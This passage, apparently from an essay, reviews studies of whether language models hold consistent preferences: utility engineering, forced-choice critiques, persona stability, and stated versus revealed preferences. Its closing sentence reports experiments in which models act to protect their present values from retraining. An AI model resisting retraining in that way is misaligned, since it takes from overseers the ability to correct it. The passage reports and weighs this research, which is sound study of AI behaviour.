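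In February 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published a larger study, "Utility Engineering". They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value *μ*<sub>*x*</sub> and a spread *σ*<sub>*x*</sub>, which allows for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is:

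*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²))

Here Φ uses the normal curve to turn the difference into a probability. If *x* has an average value of 1 and *y* of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the preferences tested for this were circular. Some results were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others.

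Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned this kind of evidence a month later in "Randomness, Not Representation". They found that models' apparent preferences changed considerably with small changes in a question's layout, and that a model's views on one set of issues were a poor guide to its views on others. They also re-examined the result about human lives, for which Mazeika and his colleagues had made the models choose one of two options. When GPT-4o could also answer that it had no preference, it usually did. A forced choice can produce a neat ranking from very weak leanings.

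A model may also answer as whatever character the conversation suggests. In 2024 Grgur Kovač and colleagues gave 21 models a standard values questionnaire after simulated conversations on various topics. Some model families were much more stable than others. When the researchers told models to play particular people, the differences between those people's values were poorly preserved across conversations, especially longer ones. Answers given in character don't tell us what the model itself wants, and it isn't clear that a language model has anything behind its roles that corresponds to an actor.

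Studies that look only at answers can't show whether a model would act on them. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung tried to test this in 2025 by asking models which topics they preferred and then letting them move around a virtual environment where they could choose between topics. They also varied the costs and rewards. The models' stated preferences generally matched their choices, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about matters such as purpose in life changed with rewordings that should have made no difference. Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured anything about the models' welfare.

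These results make it hard to say either that language models have no preferences or that they have a definite set. The models studied are older than those in use by late 2026, and the largest models in Mazeika's study were the most consistent, so newer ones may be more consistent still. But consistency wouldn't show that a model had a final end, because a model could rank 500 outcomes without contradiction and do nothing to bring any of them about. Better evidence would be a model that kept working towards an outcome over a long task, found a new route when someone blocked the old one, and gave up an easier reward to do so. Even then, its developers' instructions might explain what it did, so the test would have to use an outcome that nobody had asked for. Some experiments since 2024 suggest that models will sometimes act to protect their present values from retraining, as the finality argument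 would predict, though they may also be imitating what people have written about such machines.
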